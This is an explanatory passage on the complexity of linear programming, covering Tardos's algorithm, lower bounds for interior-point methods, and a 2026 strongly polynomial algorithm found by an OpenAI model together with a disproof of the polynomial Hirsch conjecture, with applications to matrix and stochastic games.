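In 1986, Éva Tardos greatly reduced the dependence on digits. For an integer matrix A, the number of steps in her method depends on the dimensions and on the size of the numbers in A, but not on b or c. The method is therefore strongly polynomial when the entries of A are small, as in the assignment problem, where the matrix contains only zeros and ones and the values of the pairs appear in c. In the short form of a matrix game, b and c are lists of ones and all the payoffs are in the matrix, so her theorem gives a strongly polynomial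 method for games with small whole-number payoffs but not for games whose payoffs have many digits.

Researchers later tried to make interior-point methods strongly polynomial. Xavier Allamigeon, Pascal Benchimol, Stéphane Gaubert and Michael Joswig showed in 2018 that the standard version cannot be. Such a method moves in straight steps and has to stay close to the central path, so it needs at least as many steps as the fewest straight segments that can follow the path that closely. They constructed linear programs for which this number grows exponentially. A later paper extended the result to the other common versions of the central path.

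For many classes of programs, however, a few pieces are enough. A 2025 algorithm by Allamigeon, Dadush and three colleagues takes at most about n^1.5 times as many steps as the smallest possible number of pieces, where n is the number of variables. In 2024, Dadush and his co-authors had announced that the number of pieces is small for programs in which every variable appears in at most two limits. These include sending goods through a network at the lowest cost when some are lost or gained on the way. Their October 2026 paper supplies two missing parts of the argument: a way to find a starting point without first estimating the size of the solution, and a rounding step that keeps the numbers short. They still described the general question as open.

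### The algorithm of November 2026

Five weeks later, on 24 November 2026, OpenAI answered Smale's question by publishing a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming that an internal AI model had found. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, the algorithm is deterministic, meaning it makes no random choices, and OpenAI formalised the key claims of the 58-page paper in the proof-checking language Lean.

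Another paper in the same release disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the simplex method. The textbook simplex method walks along the edges of the feasible region from corner to corner, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. The conjecture was that the shortest such route between any two corners has at most some fixed polynomial number of edges in the number of limits and variables. The disproof constructs bounded regions in which some pairs of corners are farther apart than any polynomial allows. The simplex method therefore cannot run in polynomial time if it visits only exact corners.

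Together with the 2018 result, this rules out the two most familiar ways of building a strongly polynomial algorithm: textbook simplex methods and interior-point methods that follow the central path in straight steps.

Neither obstacle has much bearing on everyday computing. Huiberts notes that the smallest region in the construction has a dimension of about 10 to the power 10¹⁹, and that real simplex software often shifts the limits slightly, so it doesn't stay on exact corners. She and her colleagues had already proved that simplex methods with such shifts can run in polynomial time. The new algorithm may not be faster in practice, because a strongly polynomial bound can still be large.

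The column player's linear program has one more variable than the game has columns, so the algorithm finds the game's value and both players' optimal strategies in a number of arithmetic operations that depends only on the numbers of rows and columns. Replacing the payoffs 3, −1, −2 and 2 in the running game with thirty-digit numbers would make each multiplication take longer but would not change the limit on the number of operations. This result does not require reducing linear programs to games.

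Adler required a reduction to be strongly polynomial so that it could not simply solve the program on the way. With this algorithm, a strongly polynomial reduction can now do that. The single games remain interesting because their matrices come almost directly from A, b and c, and because they yield proofs of duality.

The result concerns how much computation is needed, not which linear programs have solutions. The doubly infeasible example still has no optimal plan, and any algorithm can at best establish this quickly.

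The bound on the number of operations applies to a game whose payoff matrix we can write out. Some games have a short description but a huge matrix. In a stochastic game with perfect information, the players move between positions, one player chooses the move at each position, and chance may affect where it leads. If each player controls 25 positions with two moves at each, each has 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, plans that fix one move per position, so the matrix has that many rows and columns. Each additional position doubles the number of plans for the player who controls it, so even a strongly polynomial algorithm for the matrix takes exponential time in the number of positions. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists a polynomial-time algorithm for finding optimal strategies in these games as a separate advance from the algorithm for linear programming.
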